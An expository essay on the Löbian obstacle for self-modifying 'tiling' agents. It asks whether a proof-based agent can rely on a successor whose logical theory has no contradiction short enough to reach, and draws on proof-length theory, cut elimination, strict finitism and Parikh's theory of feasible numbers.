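# Whether a bounded agent can rely on an inconsistent system that has no short contradiction

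## Why an agent might settle for a successor with no short contradictions

Theorists who study self-improving machines often use a simple model in which an agent, the parent, acts only on claims it has proved. The parent can build a second agent, the successor, which also acts only on what it proves, but it must first prove that the successor will serve its goal. Mathematical logic makes this hard. In the simplest version of the model, the parent cannot even prove that the successor's reasoning is free of contradiction, and a system that contains a contradiction proves every sentence, true or false. However, the shortest proof of a contradiction may be longer than anything the successor could ever write down, so the parent could settle for a successor whose reasoning has no *short* contradiction. Can an agent with limited time and memory rationally rely on such a system, even if a much longer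 proof of a contradiction exists? The answer draws on the theory of proof length, weak theories of arithmetic and research into how agents can trust themselves.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) introduced the model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called such agents "tiling" agents because an agent that approves the building of a near-copy, which approves another near-copy in turn, produces a repeating pattern. Yudkowsky uses proof, where an engineer would use tests, because risk compounds over repeated self-modifications. If each modification has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that the goals are still intact after a thousand modifications is about 37 percent. Testing can lower the risk per step but can't eliminate it, whereas a proof from true axioms leaves no such risk, however many steps follow.

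The successor will presumably be smarter than the parent, so the parent has to judge it in abstract terms. A parent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which presents a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle. Proof suits this kind of judgment because one can prove something about all actions of a certain kind without listing them. Fallenstein and Soares think it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, and defend the model only as the best formal picture of abstract reasoning then available. Yudkowsky draws a comparison with chess, where someone who could not say how to play perfectly with infinite computing power would have no hope of building a player with a finite amount. Requiring only that the successor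 have no short contradictions brings the limit on computing power back into the model.

### Theories, proofs and explosion

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with fixed rules of proof. A proof in a theory T is a finite list of formulas that ends with the sentence to be proved, where each formula is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. "T proves A" means that a proof of A in T exists, whether or not anyone has found it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, an algorithm must be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step is correct, so that an algorithm can also decide whether a given list is a proof.

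Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, sets a slightly stronger condition: a computer must be able to recognise the axioms in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Checking a proof is then fast too. He also treats a proof as a single string of symbols, so every proof has a definite length.

The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has a few axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for every formula: if 0 has the property the formula expresses, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can recognise each one by its form.

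A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency matters because a theory T that proves both A and not-A also proves any sentence B, by an argument known as explosion.

1. A. (T proves it.)
2. A or B. (This follows from line 1, whatever B may be.)
3. B. (T also proves not-A, which leaves only the other half of line 2.)

If T is inconsistent, it proves every statement B, whatever B says. This is called explosion, and it means that an agent that acts on whatever T proves could find a proof that any act at all serves its goal. For an agent with limited resources, though, the length of that proof also matters. Logicians use 0=1 as the standard contradiction, since any theory of arithmetic refutes it in a few lines. If the shortest proof of 0=1 in T takes a billion symbols, then T proves every B in roughly a billion symbols plus a small multiple of the length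 of B. An agent that stops searching well short of a billion symbols therefore never reaches a proof that uses explosion.

### What a theory cannot prove about itself

Sentences of arithmetic can describe proofs because one can code every string of symbols as a number. For a theory T, there is a formula Prov_T(A) that is true exactly when T proves A. The arithmetic sentence Con(T), "T does not prove 0=1," then expresses the consistency of T.

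Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains a modest amount of arithmetic, T does not prove Con(T), the sentence expressing T's consistency. The theorem concerns only proofs in T, so it gives no reason to doubt T's consistency. A stronger theory may well prove Con(T), and for many theories mathematicians have arguments for consistency that they find entirely convincing. Only an inconsistent T can prove Con(T), and it does so because it proves everything. An agent that found a proof of Con(T) in T itself would therefore learn that T is inconsistent.

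Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends the point from consistency to trust in general. A reflection principle is a statement of the form "if T proves A, then A is true." By Löb's theorem, T proves this statement only for sentences A that it already proves, even when the statement looks harmless.

The argument uses three facts about provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as the Löb conditions. First, whenever T proves A, it also proves Prov_T(A). Second, T proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable. Third, T proves that if A is provable, then Prov_T(A) is provable. For any A, Gödel's method of self-reference also gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "Prov_T(L) implies A". Now suppose T proves the reflection principle for A.

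1. T proves that L implies "Prov_T(L) implies A", so it also proves that if L is provable, then "Prov_T(L) implies A" is provable.
2. If L is provable, then Prov_T(L) is provable as well. Combined with line 1, this means T proves: if L is provable, A is provable.
3. By the reflection principle, if A is provable then A. So T proves: if L is provable, then A.
4. But "if L is provable, then A" is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and hence also proves that L is provable.
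5. Lines 3 and 4 together give a proof of A in T.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is 0=1. "If T proves 0=1, then 0=1" amounts to "T does not prove 0=1", so by Löb's theorem, a T that proved this would also prove 0=1.

### The Löbian obstacle

The parent has a goal G. It performs an action b only when it has a proof in T that b leads to G, and its successor follows the same rule with the same T. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the parent then gets stuck in the following way.

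1. The parent can study the successor's design and prove in T: for every action b, if the successor does b, then T proves that b leads to G.
2. What the parent needs is stronger: for every action b, if the successor does b, then b leads to G.
3. To get from what it has to what it needs, the parent must drop the words "T proves that". This takes the reflection principle for "b leads to G", for every b that the successor might choose, and the parent must prove it in T.
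4. By Löb's theorem T proves that principle only for those b of which it already proves that they lead to G. The parent would have to vet all the successor's possible actions in advance, which is just what the Vingean principle rules out.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It is odd because the parent has no particular doubt about the successor and knows that they both reason in the same way.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine M that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would license M to act. M knows that the assistant works in M's own system S and makes no mistakes, but M has learned only that A is provable in S and cannot infer A from that. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.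 The same problem can arise without an assistant, because M may have a short proof that A is provable while the proof of A itself is too long for M ever to finish writing.

The parent can avoid this problem for a while by using a stronger theory than its successor. Let T_0 be PA, let T_1 be T_0 plus all the reflection principles for T_0, let T_2 be T_1 plus all those for T_1, and so on. A parent that reasons in T_5 can take the step it could not take before, provided the successor reasons in T_4. That successor can build one that reasons in T_3. After five generations the line reaches T_0, and the agent there cannot approve any successor that reasons even in T_0. Starting from an infinite level does not help. A parent whose theory combines all the finite levels can approve a successor at any one of them, but that successor has only finitely many levels below it. (Larger infinite levels fail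 too, because a descending sequence of ordinals, the numbers that extend counting past the finite, always ends.) Each generation can also prove less than the one that built it, which is a drawback for an agent trying to improve itself.

The obstacle does not seem to be specific to arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it for several standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S4, S5 and KD45, which economists and computer scientists use to model what agents know. The ordinary assumptions of these logics become inconsistent once the logics admit sentences that refer to themselves.

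A more direct objection is that the parent never needed a proof. The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that any agent that acts on its reasoning must already believe its logic is sound, and that this belief, which sits outside the logic, covers other agents' proofs as well as its own. The objection has some merit, since people trust arithmetic without having proved it consistent, and Weaver's M could get past its assistant problem if its programmers let it treat "S proves A" as a licence for whatever A licenses. But a belief that an agent uses to choose its actions works like an extra axiom. The parent now reasons in a larger system, made up of the old logic and the belief that the old logic is sound. A successor with the same belief also reasons in this larger system, which the parent's belief does not cover. If the belief is extended to cover itself, Löb's theorem applies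 again and the system proves everything.

Others have moved away from proof altogether. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. Abram Demski, who has kept up this line of research, describes the tiling problem in *Seeking Collaborators* as a search for the conditions under which one intelligence can trust another. In the discussion below that post, he writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because results about probabilities can be strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions. His *Understanding Trust: Project Update* of January 2026 reports a paper in which every action carries some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation. Moving away from proof may turn out to be better for building machines, but it leaves open what a parent may conclude about a successor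 that does reason by proof. The parent could make a more modest demand of such a successor.

### Asking for less

The parent requires only that T have no contradiction the successor could reach. If n is so large that the successor will never write a proof of more than n symbols, the parent can ask whether T proves a contradiction in at most n symbols and ignore longer proofs.

The finite consistency statement Con_T(n) is the sentence "T has no proof of 0=1 of length at most n." The number c(T) is the length of the shortest contradiction (proof of 0=1) in T, and it is infinite if T is consistent. So Con_T(n) is true exactly when c(T) is greater than n. Full consistency is the claim that Con_T(x) holds for every x, as Pudlák puts it in *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020).

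The sentence Con_T(n) is short even when n is enormous, because n is written in binary. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the sentence's length grows only with the logarithm of n. When n is 10^100, for example, the numeral has only 333 binary digits. A parent can easily write down the guarantee it wants, but proving it is harder.

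Gödel's second theorem does not directly rule this out. A consistent T cannot prove the general sentence "for every x, Con_T(x)", but each instance is a claim about finitely many strings, and if it is true, T can prove it by checking them all. Weaver shows that S can even prove that, for every number g, the sentence "g does not code a proof of 0=1 in S" is provable in S. If g codes no such proof, a mechanical check establishes this and S proves the sentence. If g does code one, S is inconsistent and proves every sentence. S can carry out this argument itself, but if S is consistent, it does not prove that all these sentences are true.

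The parent has to worry about the length of the proofs. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long the shortest proof of Con_T(n) in T must be, and showed that it has at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε above zero. This bound implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved that Con_T(n) holds for every n, substituting a particular n would give a proof of Con_T(n) whose length grows only with the logarithm of n, which for large n is less than Friedman's bound allows. Limiting the length of proofs does not avoid Löb's theorem either, since Andrew Critch proved a length-limited form of it in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

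Suppose the parent somehow establishes Con_T(n). It then knows that the successor will never use explosion to justify an act, and that the successor will not prove both "b leads to G" and the opposite, as long as the combined length of the two proofs stays slightly below n symbols. It does not know that what the successor proves is true, since a theory without contradictions can still prove falsehoods.

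### Consistent, or inconsistent out of reach

Two very different sorts of theory meet the demand.

T may be consistent even though the parent cannot prove it. If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, a parent that reasons in PA is in this position when it considers a successor that also reasons in PA. In this case c(T) is infinite and Con_T(n) is true for every n. The parent settled for the finite statement only because it could not prove the general one, and the successor will not reach a contradiction even if it later acquires a thousand times the memory.

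T may instead be inconsistent, with c(T) greater than n. Con_T(n) is still true, and the successor is just as safe from contradiction within the limit. But that safety now depends on the successor's proof limit as well as on the theory. An agent that can write proofs longer than c(T) can use the same theory to prove anything, if it happens on the right proof. A successor that improves itself tends to become such an agent. A hardware upgrade can therefore undo a guarantee that was correct when the parent relied on it, even if the axioms stay the same.

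The parent cannot find out which sort of theory it has by searching for a contradiction. Suppose an agent can write strings of at most n symbols and manages to check whether each one is a proof of 0=1 in T. Every check comes out negative if T is consistent, but also if T is inconsistent and c(T) is greater than n.

An artificial example shows that a consistent theory and an inconsistent one can have exactly the same proofs up to a length of n symbols. Adding the axiom "0=1 and 0=1 and 0=1 ...", repeated until it is longer than n symbols, makes a consistent theory T inconsistent. No proof of n symbols or fewer has room for this axiom, so those proofs stay the same, and no search through them can distinguish the two theories. Anyone with a short description of the axiom would see the inconsistency at once, but by reasoning about the theory rather than by searching its proofs.

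In practice the search would not get anywhere near length n. There are 2^n binary strings of length n, so an agent that can write one of them can't necessarily write them all. With a total budget of 10^30 binary symbols, an agent writing out every string in order of length would finish length 92 and run out partway through length 93. Skipping strings that are obviously not proofs would save a great deal, but the number of genuine proofs also grows exponentially with length. The search is even harder for the parent because n is the successor's limit, and a parent usually builds a successor that can do more than it can. If the search found a contradiction, that would settle the matter, since a proof of 0=1 is quick to check. An unsuccessful search rules out contradictions only at the lengths it has covered completely. For lengths from 93 to n, the parent needs an argument about T.

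## Setting the bound: what counts as a short contradiction

Before looking for that argument, the parent has to decide what it means by the length of a contradiction. The same axioms can have a contradiction of under two hundred lines with one set of rules for writing proofs, and none shorter than 10^301 lines with another.

### The doubling trick

Consider a theory T with the usual axioms for addition and powers of 2, and a predicate F with three axioms of its own:

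- F(0)
- for every x, F(x) implies F(x + 1)
- not F(2^1000)

One can read F(x) as "it is possible to count up to x". *On Feasible Numbers* (Sazonov, 1995) uses 2^1000 as its example of a number nobody could count up to, since it is larger than the number of electrons in the universe.

T is inconsistent, and the obvious way to show this is to count. F(0) gives F(1), F(1) gives F(2), and so on up to F(2^1000), which contradicts the third axiom. This proof uses the second axiom 2^1000 times, or about 10^301. A machine performing 10^18 steps every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps by now.

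There is a much shorter way. Let G(x) stand for "for every y, F(y) implies F(y + x)".

1. G(1) is just the second axiom.
2. Suppose G(a) and G(b), and take any y with F(y). By G(a), F(y + a). By G(b), applied to the number y + a, F((y + a) + b), which is the same as F(y + (a + b)). This works for every y, so G(a + b). In other words, G is closed under addition.
3. Taking a and b to be the same number x, G(x) implies G(x + x).
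4. Start from G(1) and apply line 3 a thousand times. This gives G(2), G(4), G(8) and eventually G(2^1000).
5. Put y = 0 in G(2^1000): F(0) implies F(2^1000). F(0) is an axiom, so F(2^1000), which contradicts the third axiom.

Each doubling takes four or five lines, including the step from 2^k + 2^k to 2^(k+1), so the whole contradiction takes about 5,000 lines and a few hundred thousand symbols, roughly as much text as a short novel. Pudlák (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, credits the construction of G to Robert Solovay and gives a general version. If a theory with a little arithmetic proves F(0) and the step from x to x + 1, it has a proof of F(n) whose length in symbols grows only with the square of the logarithm of n.

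The contradiction can be shortened further, from 5,000 lines to under two hundred. Let H(x) stand for G(2^x). Then H(0) is G(1), and by line 3, H(x) implies H(x + 1), so H meets the same two conditions as F and the same trick works on it. Since 1000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8, nine doublings and five additions are enough to reach H(1000), which is G(2^1000). Sazonov (2005), in *primer on vagueness*, makes a similar reduction in a related theory, where 10 routine steps replace 1,024.

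Further rounds reach much larger numbers, such as a tower 2^(2^(2^...)) of a thousand twos. Sazonov doubts that this is still a real proof. In the obvious notation each round's formula contains the previous one at least twice, so the thousandth would have more than 2^1000 symbols, and the proof exists only if the system allows abbreviations. But Pudlák gives a method, also due to Solovay, for rewriting the formulas so that each contains the previous one only once. The length of the proof then grows only polynomially with the number of rounds, even with every symbol counted. Replacing 2^1000 in the third axiom by a tower of a thousand twos would therefore not put the contradiction out of reach. (Rohit Parikh's theory of 1971, the best-known inconsistent theory with no short contradiction, uses a tower of 2^1000 twos.)

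### Proofs without lemmas

The short contradiction depends on a lemma, a fact about all numbers that line 2 establishes and line 4 uses a thousand times. In the formal systems that Gerhard Gentzen introduced in 1935, a rule called cut permits the use of lemmas. With it, one can conclude B from a proof of A and a proof of B from A. Gentzen showed that one can turn any proof into a cut-free proof of the same sentence. Every formula in a cut-free proof is part of the sentence to be proved, though possibly with different terms. G is not part of anything in T's axioms, so a cut-free proof cannot use it.

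Without G, T has no contradiction shorter than the obvious one. This follows from an argument that Pudlák uses for a similar theory. A cut-free contradiction has to use individual instances of the second axiom, "F(k) implies F(k + 1)" for particular k. If it omits the instance for some k below 2^1000, we can interpret F as true of every number up to k and false of every larger one. Then F(0), "not F(2^1000)" and every instance except the missing one are true. All the premises of the proof are therefore true, so it can't reach 0=1. A cut-free contradiction must therefore use all 2^1000 instances.

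So c(T) is above 10^301 without cut and at most some tens of thousands of symbols with it. (A theory includes its rules of proof, so strictly speaking these are two theories with the same axioms.)

Sazonov uses this to build a theory of feasible numbers with a limit near 2^1000. He allows only "normal" proofs, which correspond to cut-free proofs in another style of logic, and only terms short enough to write down. Any normal proof of a contradiction in his theory contains a term of more than 10^300 symbols. But if one adds a name for the doubling function, there is a contradiction whose terms have only about a thousand symbols.

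Sazonov calls a number "middle" if it is no larger than the logarithm of some feasible number. His theory proves that x + 1 is middle whenever x is, and also proves the negation. This strange result does not produce a contradiction, because the restriction forbids combining the two proofs. That may be acceptable in a formal study of vagueness, but an agent normally stores what it has proved and reasons from it later, which the restriction forbids. For a successor that reuses its results like this, the relevant c(T) is the small one.

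### How much shorter a proof can get

In the doubling example, lemmas cut the length from 10^301 to a few thousand lines. The gap can be much larger. For each number n, Pudlák gives a sentence that has an ordinary proof of length polynomial in n, but no cut-free proof with fewer lines than a tower of exponentials of height n. A cut-free proof needs at least 65,536 lines for n = 5 and at least 2^65,536, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, for n = 6. The gap is never larger than a tower of this general kind, because removing the cuts from a proof lengthens it by at most that much. These results concern pure logic and do not assume that any axioms are consistent.

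Other speed-ups come from stronger theories. First-order arithmetic is about numbers, second-order arithmetic is also about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic is also about sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel stated in 1936 that, for each of these systems and any computable function f, some theorem of the system has a proof of k steps in the next system up, for some number k, but takes more than f(k) steps to prove in the original system. He never published a proof. Buss, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, reports that Mostowski, in 1952, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, in 1971, proved the claim for length in symbols. Gödel had counted steps, and the first publicly known proof for steps that covers the usual language with addition and multiplication came from Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*.

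Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem is more general, since it needs only one new axiom. Let A be a sentence such that T + not-A is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can tell which sentences it proves. Then no computable function can bound the length of a theorem's shortest proof in T, given the length of its shortest proof in T + A. If T contains Robinson arithmetic, a weak part of PA without induction, every A that T does not prove meets this condition.

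1. T + not-A proves B exactly when T proves "A or B".
2. T + A proves "A or B" almost immediately, since A is an axiom. The length m of this proof depends only on the lengths of A and B.
3. So if T proves "A or B" at all, it does so in at most f(m) symbols, and a machine can check every string of that length.
4. That would be an algorithm for deciding what T + not-A proves, and there is none.

A T that meets this condition must be consistent, because explosion makes an inconsistent theory trivially decidable, but the theorem still has a consequence for shortest contradictions. Take a consistent theory S and a theorem B of S whose shortest proof in S is extremely long, but which S + A proves in a few pages. The theory S + not-B is inconsistent. Any contradiction in it can be converted into a proof of B in S with only a modest increase in length, so its shortest contradiction must be extremely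 long too. Adding A allows a contradiction of only a few pages, because the short proof of B then contradicts not-B. No computable function of the new shortest contradiction's length bounds the length of the old one. A successor that adopts a single new axiom, even a true one, can therefore make a contradiction short enough to find when even the shortest was far too long before.

Proof lengths can differ even when two theories prove exactly the same sentences. Fedor Pakhomov compares two sets of axioms for Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. Both prove every true sentence in the language of that theory. One has induction and gives short proofs that every number leaves a remainder when divided by each number up to some doubly exponential limit. The other has separate axioms for different divisors. Each axiom lists all the possible remainders,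 so proving the same thing requires an axiom of doubly exponential length.

Not every extension has such effects. *Fragments of First and Second-Order Arithmetic and Length of Proofs* (1990), a Berkeley dissertation, compares primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA) with two stronger theories. IΣ1, a part of PA with restricted induction, shortens some PRA proofs of simple equations by more than any fixed number of exponentials. RCA0 adds sets to IΣ1 and gives no significant further speed-up. So the parent can't assume that a richer language always makes contradictions shorter, but it needs a specific theorem of this kind to rule that out for a particular extension.

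### What the parent should count

The parent must therefore fix the proof system (the exact axioms, rules, notation for numbers and permitted abbreviations) before it chooses n. The notation matters because, if T had only the symbols 1 and +, the third axiom about F would contain 2^1000 ones and nobody could write it down. If the successor introduces abbreviations as it goes, the parent should treat their definitions as additional axioms and apply the bound to the enlarged theory. If the successor later adopts a new axiom or rule, the parent needs a new guarantee.

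Length should be measured in symbols. Every line contains at least one symbol, so a bound on symbols is also a bound on lines. Getting a bound on symbols from a bound on lines is much harder because a single line may contain an enormous term, as Krajíček and Pudlák point out in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*. The artificial theory whose extra axiom is too long for the successor to write has a contradiction of only two lines, so counting lines would rule it out for no good reason. A bound on symbols also lets a machine, in principle, check every string of at most n symbols, whereas Buss proved in 1991 that, for one version of Gentzen's system, no algorithm can decide whether a given statement has a proof of at most n lines.

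Relying on the successor's limited memory would also be a mistake. Pudlák suggests picturing a lecturer who may erase a formula from the blackboard once the proof no longer needs it. The smallest blackboard the lecturer can manage with corresponds to memory, and the total amount of writing corresponds to time. The obvious contradiction in T needs only a small blackboard, since the lecturer can erase F(k) as soon as F(k + 1) is written, so only the contradiction's length protects an agent from it.

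The most tempting mistake is to apply the bound to each proof separately when the agent reuses stored lemmas. Suppose that c(T) is 10^12 symbols and that the parent has established Con_T(10^9). Every second, the successor writes a proof of 10^6 symbols, a thousandth of the parent's bound, then stores the result and uses it in later proofs. Since each proof uses only axioms and earlier results, all of them joined in order form a single valid proof in T. This combined proof passes 10^9 symbols in under seventeen minutes, after which the parent's guarantee no longer covers it. After about eleven and a half days it passes 10^12 symbols, which is long enough to contain a complete contradiction even though every stored proof is short. The successor may not have found one, but the parent can no longer rule it out.

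The number n must therefore exceed the total length of all the proofs that the successor will ever write, by enough to cover a short derivation of 0=1 from two conflicting results. The proof of a stored lemma counts once, in full, however often the successor uses the lemma. Lemmas that it takes from other agents count too, so if a thousand copies share a library, n must cover all their proofs together. Forbidding the successor to use any line twice, so that it had to prove a lemma again for each use, would do little to avoid these requirements. Krajíček proved in 1994 that such a ban lengthens proofs in the standard systems only polynomially, because each line can restate everything proved so far, joined by "and".

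A lifetime budget also depends on how fast the successor's computing power grows. Suppose the successor writes 10^15 symbols of proof in its first year and the parent has established Con_T(10^30). At a constant rate, the guarantee would last 10^15 years. If the successor's computing power grows tenfold every year, its total output passes 10^30 symbols during the sixteenth year, with most of it written in that year. A bound a million times larger would add only six years.

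Growth like this can't continue forever, so the parent could use a physical limit instead of a forecast. *Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity* (Arteche, 2021) quotes Brian Rotman's estimate that an ideal computer could count to about 10^96 before using up all the mass-energy of the visible universe. The successor above would reach that figure in its eighty-second year. The estimate depends on formulas for the minimum energy per step of computation, so the parent would want a margin, which adds only a few binary digits to n.

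Smaller limits are less safe. *Feasibility*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, defends 2^1000 as a limit on all computation and adds that 2^100 or even 2^50 would do for practical purposes. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second passes 2^50 operations in about a millisecond. It would need about 40,000 years to reach 2^100, but a million such computers would need about two weeks.

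### Whether "feasible" should mean a fixed number

Philosophers have mostly criticized the idea of a largest feasible number. Strict finitism is the view that the only numbers that exist are those we can represent in practice. Michael Dummett attacked it in 1975 with an argument he called Wang's paradox: 0 is small, and if n is small then so is n + 1, so every number is small. The reasoning is the same as in the ancient sorites paradox, where removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, yet removing enough grains leaves none. Dummett concluded that predicates like "small" or "feasible" are vague in a way that makes strict finitism incoherent.

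The argument is still disputed. Ofra Magidor has replied to Dummett, and Montesano Montessori, in *On the Coherence of Strict Finitism*, judges that some of her counterarguments fail but that Dummett ultimately has no good reply to her. *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites* (2018) instead interprets vague words in nonstandard models, which satisfy the axioms of a weak arithmetic but contain numbers beyond all the ordinary ones. "Small" can then be true of 0, and true of n + 1 whenever it is true of n, without being true of every number. Arteche credits Georg Kreisel with the related result that one can consistently add to PA an axiom that *some* number is infeasible, as long as the axiom doesn't specify which. These constructions may well rescue strict finitism, but the parent can't use them because it needs a specific numeral to put in Con_T(n).

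The parent doesn't have to solve the sorites paradox, because "at most 10^96 symbols" is a precise bound that covers a proof of exactly 10^96 symbols but not one that is a single symbol longer. The exact point at which the successor's resources run out is vague, or at least unknown, but the parent only needs a number that is certainly beyond that point. Dummett's second premise is also false of any particular machine with a finite supply of energy, because there is a last symbol that the machine will write, even if nobody can say in advance which one.

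Arteche instead objects that someone who calls a contradiction infeasibly long is looking at the theory from outside, where a short argument may already show that the theory is inconsistent. This is awkward for a strict finitist, who wants the limits to apply to all reasoning. It is less awkward for the parent, which is outside the successor's theory anyway. The short argument also doesn't endanger a successor that acts only on proofs in T, since an argument *about* T is not a proof of 0=1 *in* T.

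Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, propose giving up the fixed number. They start from Dummett's argument for intuitionism, the view that we should accept a mathematical statement only when we can construct a proof of it. Dummett held that the meaning of a statement must depend on constructions we can carry out. If "can" means "can in practice", his argument seems to lead to the strict finitism he rejected. Gorbow and Linnebo's alternative, which they call feasibilism, counts a construction as feasible if the number of steps grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. Adding 1 to a number is then always feasible, so there is no largest number and no sorites paradox. They identify this view with S^1_2, a system of bounded arithmetic due to Buss in which exactly the polynomial-time functions can be proved total.

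One of their complaints about strict finitism is that a fixed limit depends on "parochial facts" about what kind of creatures we are and where we live. This seems a fair criticism of a philosophy of mathematics, but the parent's question is about one particular machine, so the answer should depend on facts about that machine and its surroundings. The parent's guarantee needs a fixed number because a shortest contradiction is a single string with a single length, while polynomial growth describes how the work a task requires rises over an endless range of inputs. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but for an input of 10 symbols it takes 10^100 steps, which is more than Rotman's computer could perform. One that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, but finishes an input of 10,000 symbols in 1,024 steps. Arteche makes the broader point that complexity theory was never about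 physical limits, but about whether a search problem has structure that an algorithm can exploit.

Polynomial growth does matter for the parent's own work, because the parent has to *prove* Con_T(n), and the proof may get longer as n grows. Whether the parent can write the proof depends on whether its length is polynomial in n itself or in the number of digits of n. If the proof needed as many symbols as the square root of n, then for n = 10^96 it would have 10^48 symbols, far too many for the parent to write. Gorbow and Linnebo measure a number by how many binary digits it has, and 10^96 has only 319. A proof whose length was the cube of that would have about 32 million symbols, which a computer could easily handle.

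## Inconsistent theories proved to have no short contradiction

An inconsistent theory with no short contradiction is easy to make if one of its axioms may be too long for the successor to write, but nobody would adopt such an axiom. Logicians have found better examples whose axioms are short enough to write down, and have proved that every contradiction in these theories is longer than any computer in the visible universe could write.

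### Parikh's theory of feasible numbers

The strict finitist Esenin-Volpin proposed a notion of feasible number on which x + 1 is feasible whenever x is, although all feasible numbers lie below some fixed number such as 10^12. In 1971 Rohit Parikh turned this idea into a formal theory, whose axioms Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, sets out. They are the axioms of PA together with some for a new predicate F, "is feasible":

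- F(0)
- F(x) implies F(x + 1)
- F(x) and F(y) together imply F(x + y) and F(x · y)
- if F(x) and y < x, then F(y)
- not F(θ), where θ is one particular enormous number

Parikh's θ is a tower of 2^1000 twos. A tower of five twos has nearly 20,000 digits. The last axiom is still short, because the theory has a symbol for the function that takes x to a tower of x twos.

The theory is inconsistent, since counting up from 0 eventually reaches θ. Parikh allows induction only for formulas that don't contain F. Without that restriction, induction would derive F(x) for every x from the first two axioms in a single step, and the contradiction would take a few lines.

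Parikh proved that, with this restriction, PA alone proves any sentence that does not contain F and has a sufficiently short proof in the theory. Since 0=1 does not contain F, a proof of 0=1 that short would mean that PA is inconsistent. In *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Buss describes theories of this kind as "almost consistent".

For contradictions, the idea of the proof is as follows.

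1. Take any proof of 0=1 in the theory and unwind every general lemma about F, so that only particular instances of the axioms remain, such as "F(7) implies F(8)" or "F(5) and F(6) imply F(30)". Let M be the number of these instances.
2. Interpret F(x) as "x is at most N", starting with N = 0. If some instance is false on this reading, raise N just enough to make it true. An instance that has become true stays true, so N rises at most M times.
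3. All the instances are now true. If θ is still greater than N, "not F(θ)" is true as well. The axioms of PA don't mention F, so they are as true as before.
4. True premises cannot lead to 0=1. A proof of 0=1 must therefore have so many instances that N reaches θ.

The length of the original proof limits M, but only loosely, because unwinding lemmas can lengthen a proof enormously. Carbone gives Parikh's estimate for the version of the theory without the axioms for addition and multiplication. Let k be the number of times the proof uses the logical axiom "A(t) implies A(x) for some x" with a formula A that contains F. Let r be the number of quantifiers in those formulas, and m the number of times the proof uses certain basic axioms about F. Then the proof cannot reach a contradiction if θ is greater than m times a tower of k(k + 1)/2 twos with r on top.

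Suppose a contradiction had fewer than 2^500 symbols. Then k, r and m would all be below 2^500, and k(k + 1)/2 would be below 2^999. Putting r on top of the tower and multiplying by m adds only a few twos to its height, so the result is still far below a tower of 2^1000 twos. Every contradiction therefore has at least 2^500 symbols, or about 10^150, which is far more than the 10^96 that the successor could write with all the energy in the visible universe.

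Restoring the axioms for addition and multiplication makes little difference. One use of them can at most square the largest number reached so far (once it is at least 2), so M instances reach roughly 2^(2^M) where they previously reached M. This adds two more twos to a tower that already has an astronomical number of them. (The estimate that Carbone quotes for the full theory asks for a far larger θ, a tower whose height is itself given by a tower, but the argument above doesn't need it.)

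### Why θ has to be so large

A much smaller θ would be more natural, but repeating the doubling trick already reaches a tower of 1,000 twos. Sazonov (2013) notes in *Ultrafinitism* that Parikh's theory can prove that number feasible too. Carbone gives a related construction by Solovay, which uses powers instead of sums. Let F_0 be F, and let F_i(x) mean "for every z, F_(i−1)(z) implies F_(i−1)(z^x)". So F_1(x) means that raising any feasible number to the power x gives a feasible number.

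1. F_0(2) follows directly from the axioms. F_1(2) holds because z^2 is z · z, and products of feasible numbers are feasible.
2. If F_i(x), then F_i(x^2), because raising z to the power x twice gives z^(x^2). This is what F_(i+1)(2) requires, so F_i(2) holds at every level i.
3. Start at level n with F_n(2). By definition, it takes F_(n−1)(2) to F_(n−1)(2^2).
4. F_(n−1)(4) takes F_(n−2)(2) to F_(n−2)(2^4), which is F_(n−2)(16). Each step down puts one more two at the bottom of the tower. At level 0 the result is that a tower of n + 1 twos is feasible.

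Four levels are enough to prove that 2^65,536 is feasible. The number of lines in the proof grows only in proportion to n, if the proof system accepts logical axioms for formulas of any complexity. A computer could therefore write out a contradiction even for a tower of a million twos.

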